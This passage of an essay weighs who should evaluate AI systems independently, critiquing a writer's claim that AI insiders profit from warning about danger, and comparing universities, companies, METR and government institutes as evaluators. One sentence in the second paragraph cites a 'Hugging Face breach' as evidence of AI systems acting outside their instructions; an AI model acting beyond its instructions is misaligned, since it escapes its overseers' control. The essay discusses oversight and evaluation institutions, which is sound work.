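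### Independence and its price

In summer 2026, Matias, who studies technology independently of the industry, read Benjamin Wilson's history of the Cold War advisers as a warning to AI scientists. He worries that AI scientists, like the advisers, will gain money and influence by describing a danger and offering more research and development as the remedy. The advisers could make "stability" mean whatever suited them, and Matias thinks insiders can do the same with "safety" and "alignment." He wants people to ask how a truth-teller with inside knowledge got that position and who benefits from the claims.

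Matias mostly draws parallels and does not show that any particular AI scientist is hiding an interest. He is also too suspicious of warnings about harms that have not happened yet. Physicists had to judge missile defenses before anyone fired a nuclear missile at one, and their warning about decoys was sound. Since the Hugging Face breach, concern about AI systems acting outside their instructions is no longer based only on forecasts. But his advice to look at who benefits applies to every group in this field, including his own. He admits that scientists who call for independent testing are asking for money too, and says he wants "stable middle-class jobs" for people who do this testing in government, nonprofits, universities and auditing firms.

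Tenure is the best argument for doing some of this work at universities. A tenured professor can publish a finding that embarrasses a company and keep her job even if the company never invites her back, whereas METR's work depends on companies inviting it in. Universities can also spend years on a verification method that no treaty yet requires, as Princeton did for warheads. Their students can learn from people in several disciplines before an employer narrows their work.

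A professor without access to the most capable AI models may be independent but have little to say about them. Outside scientists could use physics to analyze decoys without seeing a secret warhead design, but they have no comparable laws for working out what a secret AI model will do. Evaluators also get only a short time with a new model, which doesn't suit thesis research. Companies, government institutes and nonprofits have a strong advantage in evaluating these models. Universities have a better chance with chips, cryptography and other methods that anyone can test in public, and with teaching future evaluators to question the terms they work under.

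Oxford's funding may run out before anyone can judge whether its training works. If the four-year grant began when Open Philanthropy awarded it in March 2025, it will end in spring 2029, when many of the first doctoral students will have just started looking for jobs.
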